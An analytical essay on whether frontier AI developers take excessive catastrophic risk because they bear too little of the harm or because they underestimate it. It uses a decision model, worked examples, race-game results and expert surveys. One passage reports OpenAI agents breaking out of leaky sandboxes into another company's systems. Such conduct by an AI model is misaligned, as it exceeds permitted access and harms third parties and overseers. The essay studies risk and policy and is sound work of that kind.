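# Misaligned incentives and mistaken beliefs as explanations of excessive AI risk-taking

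## The two explanations and why the difference matters

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may be running a greater risk of large-scale disaster than society should accept. People who think so usually explain it in one of two ways. Either the companies judge the danger roughly correctly and go ahead because most of the damage would fall on others, or they sincerely believe the danger is smaller than the evidence suggests.

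Suppose two companies build the same dangerous AI system and release it on the same day. The directors of the first, the sheltered company, estimate the chance of a catastrophe at one in twenty. They release it anyway because they have already sold most of their shares, a court could take no more from the company than it owns, and nearly all the victims would be strangers. The founder of the second, the confident company, has invested everything she has in it, and a catastrophe would ruin her. She releases the system because she estimates the chance at one in a million. If one in twenty is about right, the public faces the same danger from both companies, and nobody could tell from the releases alone which company had which reason.

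### Catastrophe, excess and externality

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses "catastrophic" for events with devastating consequences for vast numbers of people. The worst of these are existential catastrophes, from which humanity could not recover. Extinction is the clearest example. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two ways such damage could occur: people lose control of an AI system, or someone severely misuses one.

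A developer takes excessive risk when it goes ahead even though the best available estimate is that the expected harm to everyone exceeds the benefit to everyone. Expected harm is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. Whether a risk is excessive depends only on the odds when the developer decides, not on whether harm follows.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants to use lawsuits to reduce AI risk, gave an example in a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. A company has a 50% chance of making a hundred billion dollars and a one in a million chance of destroying the world. Weil called this a good bet for the company and a bad one for the world. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, had mentioned earlier that US agencies value a life at about ten million dollars. At that figure, eight billion lives are worth 80 quadrillion dollars, so a one in a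 million chance of losing them is an expected loss of 80 billion, which exceeds the company's expected profit of 50 billion. The company's own expected loss would be only one million dollars, even if it had a trillion dollars to lose. This calculation leaves out customers' gains, which could be large enough to make the bet good for the world. It also leaves out future generations, and counting them would make the bet far worse.

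An externality is a cost that a decision imposes on other people and that the decision-maker isn't charged for. Its size depends partly on law and custom. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models firms that choose how many AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) to deploy and how much to spend on checking them. The key variable is how much of the unchecked risk a firm bears itself, through liability, insurance or lost reputation. As that amount approaches zero, spending on checks falls to the minimum feasible level.

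Extinction is an unusual externality because it would kill the developer too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) distinguishes it for this reason from the textbook case, in which outsiders bear all the harm. Weil grants this but replies that a person who destroys the world does not feel the loss of eight billion other people the way he feels the loss of his own life.

The incentive diagnosis is that developers judge the risk roughly correctly but bear too little of it, or gain too little by holding back alone while competitors continue. The sheltered company fits this diagnosis, as does a case in Katja Grace's *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022). Someone must decide whether to deploy the largest AI model yet built and thinks there is a 1% chance that this is the model that threatens humanity. Cancelling the project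 would badly damage their career. They care a great deal about humanity's future, but less than ten times as much as they care about their career. At a 1% risk, they would have to care roughly a hundred times as much for stopping to seem worthwhile, so they could go ahead without malice or a false belief.

The belief diagnosis is the view that developers sincerely believe the risk is lower than the evidence suggests. The confident company fits this diagnosis. A company that privately fears a disaster but publicly dismisses the risk fits the incentive diagnosis instead, because its public claims are not sincere. A company can have both problems, and money may help produce its belief that the risk is low.

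### What makes an estimate mistaken

An insurer that expects two claims from every hundred drivers and receives six can measure its mistake from its own records. Nobody has such records for AI catastrophes. Lohn (2026) points out in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that there is little empirical evidence, and that experts often give their best guess instead.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they know of only three ways a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic of a probability: induction from the frequency of similar past events, deduction from an accepted theory of how the thing behaves, and personal judgement. They argue that induction fails for extinction by AI because there is no reference class, that is, no set of comparable cases to count. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions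 About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* (2026) is ruder about AI company staff who each have a personal percentage for human extinction, and compares the exercise to a late-night student argument.

Although nobody knows the true risk, a developer's estimate can be wrong in the sense that the available evidence supports it poorly. Weil relies on the same idea when he describes what a jury would have to decide after an AI accident. It would ask what the people who trained and deployed that particular system "should have thought the risk was" when they did so, and would not need the overall probability that AI will end humanity. If a company watches its system get past a safeguard in testing and leaves its estimate unchanged without being able to say why, that estimate is poorly supported whatever the true risk is. Overestimates can fail in the same way, for instance when someone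 counts every software fault as a step towards extinction.

Waiting to see whether a release goes badly is a weak test of how risky it was. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten still expects nothing terrible to happen nine times out of ten. An uneventful release is almost as likely if the chance is one in ten as if it is one in a million, so it gives very little reason to switch between those estimates.

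Disagreement alone does not establish the belief diagnosis, since a developer's estimate may be lower than a critic's and still fall within the range that the evidence allows, and on present evidence that range may be wide. The objection from missing frequencies, if it succeeds, also damages the incentive diagnosis, because calling a risk "excessive" relies on a best estimate too. Narayanan and Kapoor confine their objection to public policy and accept that forecasts may help companies with their own decisions, so the question of what a developer ought to believe remains open.

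We can call a risk excessive without knowing its exact probability, as long as we know that the probability is above the break-even point. In Weil's example, with the values used above, that point is about one in 1.6 million. If the evidence supports a probability of several per cent, more precision hardly matters. But if it supports only "very small", we can't tell whether the probability is one in a million or one in ten million, which fall on opposite sides of the break-even point. Lohn recommends using other tools for handling uncertainty alongside probabilities.

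### Whether the risk is excessive at all

Both explanations assume that AI risk-taking is excessive, which many informed people deny. The dispute became very public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, ChatGPT maker OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". The science writer Philip Ball quotes the accusation in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) and rejects the extinction scenario behind it.

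The broadest support for Coxon's side comes from surveys of expert opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study that collected expert judgements from 272 people over several rounds. Even if companies and governments adopted cost-effective safeguards, the participants put the probability of catastrophe above 5% for all 24 risks they considered, and above 10% for five of them. Many risk management frameworks would class a 10% chance over five years as intolerable. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. By his account, over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

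These are opinions about an event without precedent, and the Delphi study acknowledges that biases may have inflated its figures. "Intolerable" is also not quite the same test as "excessive", since a tolerance threshold leaves out the benefits. Still, the surveys establish that concern extends well beyond a few alarmed employees.

Pinker (2026), by contrast, is sceptical of extinction scenarios in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* and disputes Alexander's estimate of between one in five and one in three. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Arthur Cerf in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (2026) that "superintelligence" is a term from science fiction. Narayanan and Kapoor develop an alternative view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They class AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies, and object to treating it as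 something like a separate species.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now the head of his own AI company, has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). That summer OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. LeCun blamed such incidents on leaky sandboxes, the sealed environments in which companies test their systems (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*). He may well be right about the cause, but this is not very reassuring, because a company that tests powerful agents in a leaky sandbox has been careless, and Hendrycks and colleagues count organisational accidents among their four sources of catastrophe. Whether LeCun is an example of the belief diagnosis or has judged the matter correctly depends on whether the evidence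 supports a substantial risk.

Some executives defend the industry's motives as well as its estimates. Jensen Huang heads Nvidia, which supplies the chips for most large AI models. In CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026), he gave a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 and added that Nvidia would lose value if the industry's products were unsafe. His first claim covers only one date and the most extreme outcome. His second is an argument that the incentives are already sound, but it holds only until the harm exceeds what the company is worth. CBS News puts Nvidia's market value at $5.3 trillion. If each life is valued at $10 million, that equals about 530,000 deaths, and shareholders would lose nothing more if the toll were higher. In Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’* (2026), an Amazon spokesperson similarly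 denied that the company faces a choice "between progress and safety".

Someone can reject talk of extinction and still think developers are reckless. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismisses the 2030 scenario but maintains that many of the risks are real. In a passage that Talking Points Memo reproduces, he also finds plausible evidence in Coxon's account of "dangerous thought processes" at two leading companies. The Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) counsels calm but also urges Congress to clarify who is liable for harm to outsiders. A catastrophe can fall well short of ending the world, so much of the case that developers take excessive risks would hold even if Pinker and Jordan were right about superintelligence.

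### Why the cause matters for the remedy

Suppose the risk is excessive. Filan asked Weil how he could tell whether most of it comes from "externalities versus individual irrationality". ("Irrationality" is a little strong, since a careful person can also make a badly supported estimate.) Weil's proposal assumes that the heads of AI companies know roughly how dangerous their systems are but lack a reason to care enough. This puzzled Filan, because many people put the probability of doom from AI development above 10%, and such a disaster would be very bad for the companies too. Someone who believed those odds would seem to have a strong selfish reason to stop.

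*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) raises a similar doubt. It presents the AI race as a coordination failure that leaves every participant worse off. The most severe version of the argument assumes that developers consider catastrophic risk when they make decisions. The paper calls that assumption tenuous, because developers may discount the danger or believe that they can control advanced AI.

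The answer determines which policies could work. If a law made developers pay in full for any harm they cause, and they were able to pay, the sheltered company would have to count costs that it used to leave to strangers. It puts the odds of harm at one in twenty, so it would probably hold the system back. The confident company would face a much larger bill too, but it puts the odds at one in a million and would release on schedule. Stopping it would require either changing the founder's mind with better evidence or basing the decision on someone else's estimate, such as an insurer's. Weil looks to the second approach. Better evidence wouldn't stop the sheltered company, because its directors already believe in the danger.

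## A simple model of the decision, and what each explanation predicts

Two short inequalities capture the difference between the sheltered company and the confident one. Let B be society's whole gain if a developer releases an AI system, including the developer's own profit, and let H be the total harm if the release ends in catastrophe. The best estimate, p, is the probability of catastrophe that the available evidence best supports. Society should go ahead when

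B > p × H

The developer compares different quantities. Its own gain is b. The developer's estimate, q, is the probability of catastrophe that it believes and acts on. The borne share, s, is the fraction of the total harm that counts as a cost in its own decision. It goes ahead when

b > q × s × H

The right-hand side is the developer's perceived cost. Now hold the gains and probabilities fixed and let the possible harm grow. Society should stop once H reaches B/p, but the developer carries on until H reaches b/(q × s). Dividing the second limit by the first gives the factor by which the risk that the developer accepts exceeds the risk that society should accept:

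(p/q) × (1/s) × (b/B)

The term p/q measures mistaken belief. It is 1 for a developer with an accurate estimate and 50,000 for the confident company, whose founder mistook a one in twenty chance for one in a million. The term 1/s grows as more of the harm falls on other people. The last term, b/B, is usually below 1 because customers keep part of the gain, which makes the developer more cautious. If the product of these terms is above 1, some releases will seem worthwhile to the developer but be excessive for society.

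This model is an original synthesis, but similar models have been published. The closest is in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), where a developer can sell a system to N households and every sale does a little harm to all of them. The developer releases the system if the price covers the harm it expects to suffer itself, which is χ (chi) times the harm it expects one household to suffer. A planner acting for society would count the harm to the developer and all N households, using society's estimate of that harm. Dividing the planner's condition by the developer's gives (N + χ)/χ, which corresponds to 1/s, multiplied by the ratio of society's expected harm to the developer's, which corresponds to p/q. With a million households and a χ of 1, the first factor alone is about a million. Their model has no b/B term because the developer is a monopolist that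 charges every household the most it would pay, and so captures the whole gain.

That missing term matters for the incentive explanation. The economist Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, asks whether private decisions about AI are inefficient. If a developer has an accurate estimate, bears a fifth of the harm and captures a fifth of the gain, the factor is 1 × 5 × 1/5 = 1, and the developer decides as society would. Incentives therefore make risk-taking excessive only when the developer's share of the harm is smaller than its share of the gain.

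### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm. The release would bring society $100 billion, of which the developer would keep $20 billion. The evidence supports a 2% chance of catastrophe, but the developer believes the chance is 0.1%. The developer would bear 1% of the harm, as it would if it were worth $100 billion and lost everything.

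Society's expected harm is 2% of $10 trillion, or $200 billion. That is twice the $100 billion gain, so the risk is excessive. The developer goes ahead because it perceives a cost of only $100 million against a gain of $20 billion. Society's ratio of harm to gain is 400 times (20 × 100 × 0.2) the developer's perceived ratio of cost to gain.

Full liability, if the developer had the money to pay, would raise s to 100%. The perceived cost would rise a hundredfold to $10 billion, half of what the developer stands to gain, so it would still go ahead. Correcting the belief without changing liability would raise the perceived cost to $2 billion, and the developer would again go ahead. Making both changes would raise the perceived cost to $200 billion, ten times the gain, and the developer would stop.

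Because the causes multiply, we can't sensibly say what percentage of the release was due to each, just as we can't say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. Doubling s has the same effect on the decision as doubling q.

Making a developer well informed and fully liable can also leave it too cautious. If the evidence supported a 0.5% chance of harm, the expected harm would be $50 billion, half of society's gain. The developer would still refuse to proceed, because $50 billion is more than its own gain of $20 billion.

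### When one cure is enough

Milder faults give different results. The table below varies q and s but keeps the gains, the harm and the best estimate the same. The developer stops if its perceived cost exceeds $20 billion.

| Developer's estimate (q) | Borne share (s) | Perceived cost now | With full liability only | With correct belief only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | $0.1 billion: goes ahead | $10 billion: goes ahead | $2 billion: goes ahead |
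| 0.5% | 1% | $0.5 billion: goes ahead | $50 billion: stops | $2 billion: goes ahead |
| 0.1% | 20% | $2 billion: goes ahead | $10 billion: goes ahead | $40 billion: stops |
| 0.5% | 20% | $10 billion: goes ahead | $50 billion: stops | $40 billion: stops |

Full liability is enough by itself if q is above 0.2%, a tenth of the best estimate, so it works even if the developer underestimates the danger by nearly a factor of ten. Correct belief is enough by itself if s is above 10%.

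Ten per cent of a $10 trillion harm is $1 trillion, and few companies could lose that much. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that a company can buy at most $20 billion of insurance, and Weil's figure on AXRP was about $10 billion. Both are at most 0.2% of the harm. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, also looked at which developers could pay $20 billion from their own assets. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, since each has net assets in the hundreds of billions, but many of the start-ups could not, given their finances in 2025. He concluded, to his surprise, that inability to pay is not the main distortion in this industry.

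His conclusion applies better to a $20 billion accident than to a $10 trillion one. Because a company can lose no more than it is worth, s shrinks as H grows. For the company worth $100 billion, s is 1% when the harm is $10 trillion and 0.1% when it is $100 trillion.

Besides money, s includes lost reputation, as does the "priced liability wedge", the version of s in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. Conscience also raises s, since a person who cares about strangers counts some of their suffering as a loss. A race can lower s. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the leading company and its rival suffer the same ruin whichever of them causes it. The loss from ruin therefore appears on both sides when the leader compares deploying first with letting the rival do so, and it cancels out. A developer in that position has an s near zero even though the catastrophe would kill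 its own staff.

The model treats p as a single number. If the evidence supports anything from 0.5% to 5%, the expected harm ranges from $50 billion to $500 billion, so it could be smaller or larger than society's $100 billion gain. Lashkari raises the possibility of ambiguity aversion, which means judging each option by the least favourable probability in the range. Under that rule society should stop, because at 5% the expected harm exceeds the gain.

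The model also reduces the choice to releasing or not releasing, although a company can try a system on a few users first. Guerreiro and colleagues include such trials, and cite the restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a real example. Running a trial doesn't rule out misaligned incentives or mistaken beliefs. In their model, an optimistic developer that bears little of the harm may also run a trial, but with more users than a planner would allow.

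### Telling the explanations apart

Published accounts disagree about which term leads to excessive risk-taking. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) attributes underinvestment in safety largely to companies' inability to pay, racing, and regulation that lags behind the technology, all of which affect s. Trout lists several distortions that affect s, but adds the overconfidence of founders in a young industry, which affects q.

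The developer's decision depends only on q multiplied by s, so an observer cannot distinguish the two explanations from releases alone. A developer with an estimate (q) of 0.1% and a borne share (s) of 1% makes the same choices as one with an estimate of 1% and a borne share of 0.1%. To distinguish the explanations, an observer needs to see q or s directly, or find an event that changes only one of them. The table below gives six such tests. The predictions follow from the model and are part of the same synthesis.

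| Test | Prediction if incentives are the cause | Prediction if beliefs are the cause | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal against outside estimates | Private estimates are about as high as those of informed outsiders | Private estimates are lower, even in documents nobody expected to publish | The outsiders may be the ones in error |
| Response to new liability | Care rises to about the level outsiders would choose | Care rises but stays well below that level | Fear of losing a race can outweigh the bill |
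| Response to new evidence of danger | Little change, because the company believed it already | Estimates rise, and care rises with them | Public evidence also brings regulators and lawsuits |
| Personal exposure to the danger | Decision-makers keep themselves and their money away from it | They share it without much worry | Nobody can avoid a global catastrophe by staying away |
| Willingness to accept liability or insure | Strong resistance to any liability the company could actually pay | Easy acceptance of liability, but reluctance to pay an insurer's price | Fear of mistaken courts |
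| Concealment of risk findings | The company hides findings that it knows are bad | It has little to hide, though it may not have looked | Companies keep secrets for ordinary reasons |

These predictions are for the pure cases. When a developer has both misaligned incentives and mistaken beliefs, each cause can hide the other. In the worked example, where both are present, a new liability law does not stop the release, which looks like proof that the developer doesn't believe in the danger. A convincing new study doesn't stop it either, which looks like proof that the developer doesn't care.

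Spending on precautions is a more sensitive measure than the release itself. To the developer, a safeguard that halves the risk is worth half the perceived cost. In the worked example, that is $50 million before the liability law and $5 billion after it. For a developer with the correct estimate of 2%, the figures would be $1 billion and $100 billion. The law makes the safeguard worth a hundred times more to both developers, so a sharp increase in spending does not rule out a mistaken belief. The level of spending after the law is more informative than the increase. However, better-behaved systems need less checking, as *Some Simple Economics of AGI* points out, so a company that spends little may simply have a safer product.

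#### Estimates and evidence

Comparing internal estimates with outside ones is the most direct test, since it bears on q itself, but it needs a trustworthy outside figure. Lashkari lists biases that may affect the leading survey of AI experts, which had 2,778 respondents. One is probability compression, the habit of pulling extreme probabilities towards the middle, which could turn a one in a million chance into a few per cent. Another is framing, and he quotes critics who think the questions came from people already worried about extinction. If those critics are right, a developer whose private estimate is below the survey's may be the better judge. The developer may also know things about its own system that outsiders don't.

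The internal figure can also be misleading, because people adjust what they say according to how it will affect them. Guerreiro and colleagues show that if developers who reported more optimistic beliefs had to pay a higher tax, they would pretend to be pessimists. With investors, they would be tempted to exaggerate their optimism instead. An engineer's note written before anyone was thinking about taxes or lawsuits is therefore better evidence of q than a chief executive's interview.

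New evidence of danger cleanly distinguishes the two explanations only while it stays private. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the whole American nuclear industry faced a public and regulatory backlash, and Trout expects something similar if an AI accident becomes notorious. A developer that becomes careful after such an event may have learned that its systems are dangerous, but it may equally be responding to customers and regulators, whose anger raises s without changing q. The belief diagnosis gains much more support if a company delays a release because of a worrying laboratory result that nobody outside has seen.

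#### Liability, insurance and exposure

A developer that doesn't believe in the risk would largely ignore a new liability law, like the confident company, but ignoring the law doesn't prove that a developer disbelieves in the risk. Trout asks readers to imagine that OpenAI and xAI had to hold $20 billion in cash at all times against a major accident, or even $80 billion, and doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently. He attributes much of this to competition. A start-up that expects to fail if it falls behind will worry more about next year's revenue than about a rare accident, however likely it thinks the accident is.

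A company's attitude to liability should reveal a lot about how likely it thinks a catastrophe is, because the expected cost of full liability depends on that belief. A company that puts the chance of a $10 trillion harm at one in a million should regard full liability as a cost of $10 million. At 2%, the cost is $200 billion. If a company claims to believe the lower probability but fights liability as if it believed the higher one, there is reason to doubt its claim.

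But the optimist may have an honest reason to oppose liability. Suppose she also sees a one in a thousand chance that a court will wrongly blame her company for a $100 billion loss. That risk has an expected cost of $100 million, ten times that of the catastrophe itself. Weil told AXRP that jury errors would do little damage to incentives as long as they were not systematically biased, but an optimist will expect such a bias because she thinks nearly everyone else overestimates the danger. Others may oppose liability for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* warns that lawsuits could halt the field's dynamism, and notes that lawyers have struggled to say what standard of care a software developer should meet.

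Accepting liability can be equally hard to interpret, because the promise is informative only if the company could keep it. A company worth $100 billion that promises to pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe can pay at most $100 billion. Even at a 2% chance of catastrophe, its expected cost is $2 billion, which it might accept for a gain of $20 billion.

A company's refusal to buy insurance fits both explanations. An insurer that believed in the 2% chance would charge at least $400 million for $20 billion of cover, while a person who believed in one in a million would value the same cover at $20,000 and turn it down. A company that expects to go bankrupt before it has paid its victims has no use for the cover either. Suitable cover may also be unavailable. Trout finds, for example, that existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from the failure of critical infrastructure. He adds that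 people and firms tend to neglect rare disasters, partly because they may round very small probabilities down to zero.

Exposure to a danger is the best evidence of a decision-maker's beliefs when she could have avoided it. A designer who takes her children on the first flight of her own aircraft probably thinks it is safe. AI executives could not opt out of extinction, so the fact that they would die with everyone else is almost no evidence of what they believe. How they invest their own money is a little more informative, but a founder might keep her shares to retain control of the company, to have a chance at an enormous profit, or to avoid alarming investors by selling.

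#### Concealment

A developer may hide a bad test result because it believes the danger is real, but a sincere optimist may hide the same result because she expects journalists to misread it. Companies also protect trade secrets, and publishing details of a dangerous capability could help someone misuse it. How the company treats the result internally is more revealing. If it keeps the finding from the public but tells its own staff to stay away from the system, it believes the finding. If everyone ignores the report and keeps using the system as before, they may well have thought it was wrong.

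## Why a developer who sees the danger might still go ahead

The incentive diagnosis assumes that a sane person could think a product might kill everyone and release it anyway, which sounds odd. Katja Grace argues in an article for AI Impacts that someone with ordinary values could do this. In one of her examples, a man can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human lawyer for $10,000. He believes that the AI pursues bad goals of its own, and that humanity is gradually losing power as resources move to such systems. He cares about this, but his own choice makes very little difference and the human lawyer would cost him an extra $9,900, so he hires the AI.

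In Grace's other example, someone must decide whether to deploy a model that has a 1% chance of being the dangerous one. This is the same kind of choice with more at stake. Grace adds that the disaster may come decades after the decision, and that people usually care much less about strangers in the future than about themselves today. As evidence, she notes that people rarely send much of their wealth to poorer people who would benefit more from it. She concludes only that knowing about the danger won't reliably remove the incentive to deploy, which leaves open whether AI companies are acting on such incentives.

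Weil's bet also shows how much risk a company might accept for an even chance of $100 billion. With a trillion dollars to lose, it should refuse only if the risk exceeds 5%. Society's break-even point was about one in 1.6 million, so any risk between these two figures would be worth taking for the company but bad for the world.

The estimates above 10% that puzzled Filan exceed even the company's limit. When Weil asked on AXRP whether people meant the risk from a specific system, Filan said that perhaps they meant AI development in general. The distinction makes a big difference to the incentives. If a hundred releases contribute equally to a 10% risk, each adds only about 0.1%, so nobody who approves a release has to decide whether to accept the whole 10%.

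### Dying along with everyone else

Filan's doubt still applies when a single system looks very dangerous. A developer who releases it is risking his own life, which suggests that he doesn't believe in the risk. This favours mistaken beliefs as the explanation.

Imagine a developer who would accept at most a 5% chance of death in return for everything success would bring him. If only he can build a certain system, and he thinks it carries a 10% risk of extinction, he refuses. Now suppose rivals will build similar systems whatever he does, imposing a 9% risk on everyone, including him. If he joins them, the total rises by only one percentage point, to 10%. The increase is small because the systems use similar methods, so a flaw that made his system deadly would probably be present in theirs as well.

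| | Risk if he stays out | Risk if he builds | His decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals stay out | 0% | 10% | Refuses to add 10 points |
| Rivals build | 9% | 10% | Accepts 1 more point |

The developer has the same values and the same opinion of the technology in both rows. The rows differ in how much of the danger he could avoid by holding back. A person can therefore believe AI has a 10% chance of killing him, dislike that risk intensely and still build the technology.

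The table also shows that restraint could last. If every developer is like this one and expects the others to hold back, none of them wants to build. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each run after a hare if they expect the others to leave. Excessive risk would be harder to avoid if ten developers each added one point of risk independently. Each would build even if the others stopped, because one point is well below his limit. Together they would create a risk of nearly 10%, about twice what any of them would accept. That is a prisoner's dilemma, in which trust is not enough and an agreement needs enforcement.

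The AI researcher David Krueger attacks this reasoning in *Marginal risk is BS*. He imagines a biology laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic. Its conduct would not become acceptable if another laboratory turned out to be equally careless. Krueger also thinks that counting only one developer's share of the risk reduces the figure less than one might expect. There are three to ten leading AI developers, depending on how one counts, so each one's share should be roughly a third to a tenth of the total. If the total is a serious chance of extinction, a tenth of it is still far too much.

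A commenter on the essay showed that the share can be much smaller. Suppose each of three developers has an 80% chance of building a system powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first such system has a 90% chance of being misaligned, meaning its goals conflict with human interests. The risk of doom is then about 89%. Without the third developer it would be about 86%, so the third can truthfully say it adds less than three points. Krueger accepted that his estimate was too simple, but replied that a lone developer would hardly want to take such a gamble, which makes the problem one of coordination.

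Krueger's moral objection seems right, but it does not count against the incentive diagnosis, because developers may reason this way even though they shouldn't. Some companies have already written a version of this reasoning into their safety policies. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes how these policies let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

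### When shared ruin cancels out

In the worked case, the developer still counts the one point of risk that he adds. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance scholar David Tan describes a race in which even that consideration disappears. Two players are competing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any intellectual work a human can. The only uncertainty is which of them will deploy it first.

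Let V be the value of winning and I the cost of deploying. D is the loss that a catastrophe would cause each player, and both have the same estimate, q, of its probability. In the simplest version the winner takes the whole prize, so the expected payoffs are:

Going first: (1 − q) × V − q × D − I

Going second: − q × D

The player who goes second gets no prize but suffers the catastrophe all the same. Subtracting the second payoff from the first removes the shared loss, q × D, and leaves the advantage of going first:

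(1 − q) × V − I

A player should go first whenever this is positive, however large D is.

As an invented example, suppose that winning is worth $1 trillion, deployment costs $100 billion, and a catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening and would cost each player $10 trillion. The player who goes first expects to lose $1.3 trillion, while the player who goes second expects to lose $2 trillion. Going first is therefore $700 billion better, though still a terrible deal. If the catastrophe were twice as costly, each player would expect to lose another $2 trillion, and the advantage of going first would still be $700 billion.

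Without a rival, the same player would deploy only for a prize worth more than about $2.6 trillion, but with one, a prize above $125 billion is enough. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", and it widens as the possible catastrophe gets worse. He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. The damage from a nuclear war is then a reason only against striking first, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

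The cancellation depends heavily on what happens if a player waits. In Tan's model, the second player waits while the rival deploys an equally dangerous system. If the rival also waited, the payoff from waiting would be zero, and nobody would choose an expected loss of $1.3 trillion instead. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who built a 2025 model for the research organisation RAND, found that mutual restraint can be stable if the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. He replies that they model the choice before a race begins, whereas in his model the rival is already accelerating. The two results are therefore compatible, and which one applies to AI depends on whether the leading developers could still persuade each other to stop.

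The assumption that the winner takes everything matters just as much. If the player who went second received half the prize, there would be no advantage in paying to go first. For companies, half may be more realistic than nothing, since second place in a large market can be very profitable. The winner-take-all assumption fits governments better, because they may fear that a rival with superior AI would dominate them. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind.

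Beliefs about the danger still matter. D cancels, but q still affects the chance of surviving to enjoy the prize. With the numbers above, a player would race if it estimated the chance of catastrophe at below 90% and wait if its estimate was higher. Evidence that catastrophe was almost certain would therefore stop this race, but evidence that raised the estimate from 20% to 50% would not.

### When the most reckless player sets the pace

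Tan's players choose only whether to deploy first. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), developers choose how tightly to restrict their systems. Looser restrictions make a system stronger but also more dangerous. If any system exceeds an unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Otherwise, the developers compete for a prize, and those with stronger systems are more likely to win.

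A developer whose system is more tightly restricted than a rival's can loosen its restrictions to the rival's level without adding danger, because the rival's system already determines the risk of catastrophe. Doing so improves the developer's chance of winning, so all the developers end up with equally loose restrictions. Loosening them further does add danger, and the developer who values the prize most is the first to find it worthwhile. If that developer loosens its restrictions, the others follow. Its preferences alone determine which levels of risk are stable, however cautious the others are.

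In Polborn's model, "reckless" means eager to win. All the players agree about the danger, so no one is mistaken about it. A developer who was no more eager than the others but underestimated the danger could lead them to take the risk too, much as a reckless one does.

Polborn gives an example in which winning is worth only a tenth as much to each player as a catastrophe would cost them. For certain victory, such a player would accept a risk of about 9%. The outcome depends on how much a small lead matters:

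| Chance that a system 10% stronger than its only rival wins | Lowest stable risk with two players | Lowest stable risk with ten players |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 7% | 3% |
| 95% | 42% | 21% |

When a small lead is nearly decisive, two players each accept a 42% risk of catastrophe for a 29% chance of the prize. If both kept their systems almost completely safe, each would have about a 50% chance of the prize. Both would much prefer that outcome, but neither can bring it about alone.

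Two rivals are the worst case because a developer with a slight advantage is much more likely to beat one opponent than nine. This is unusual, since externalities normally get worse as more people share the harm. The result depends on Polborn's assumption that only the least restricted system creates danger. If each developer adds a separate chance of an accident, as Krueger supposes, having more developers can make everyone less safe. Polborn also assumes that the only drawback of restrictions for a developer is a lower chance of winning. In practice, safety work can be expensive, which gives developers another reason to neglect it.

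Polborn's own historical case suggests that shared ruin can deter people even in a desperate race. In 1942, scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would stop if the chance was more than about three in a million, a remarkably low limit for a man who thought he was racing Nazi Germany. Polborn doubts that anyone could have calculated the chance so precisely and suggests that perhaps 1% was more realistic. If so, Compton was willing to accept very little risk but underestimated how much there was, which fits the explanation based on mistaken beliefs.

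*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyses the choices of 338 participants who competed in pairs. In each round, a participant chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also increased the risk that a participant who won or tied would suffer a setback. The cap on this risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair.

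Participants facing a maximum risk of 90% behaved no more safely than those facing 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. They were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had done so and when they had fallen behind. These results would make sense if competition matters more than the size of the danger. However, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned hypotheses had failed, and the effect of falling behind was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. Because the setback affected only the participant who had taken the risk, the experiment is evidence about the pressure of a race but provides little evidence about whether shared ruin cancels out.

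### Mistakes about rivals

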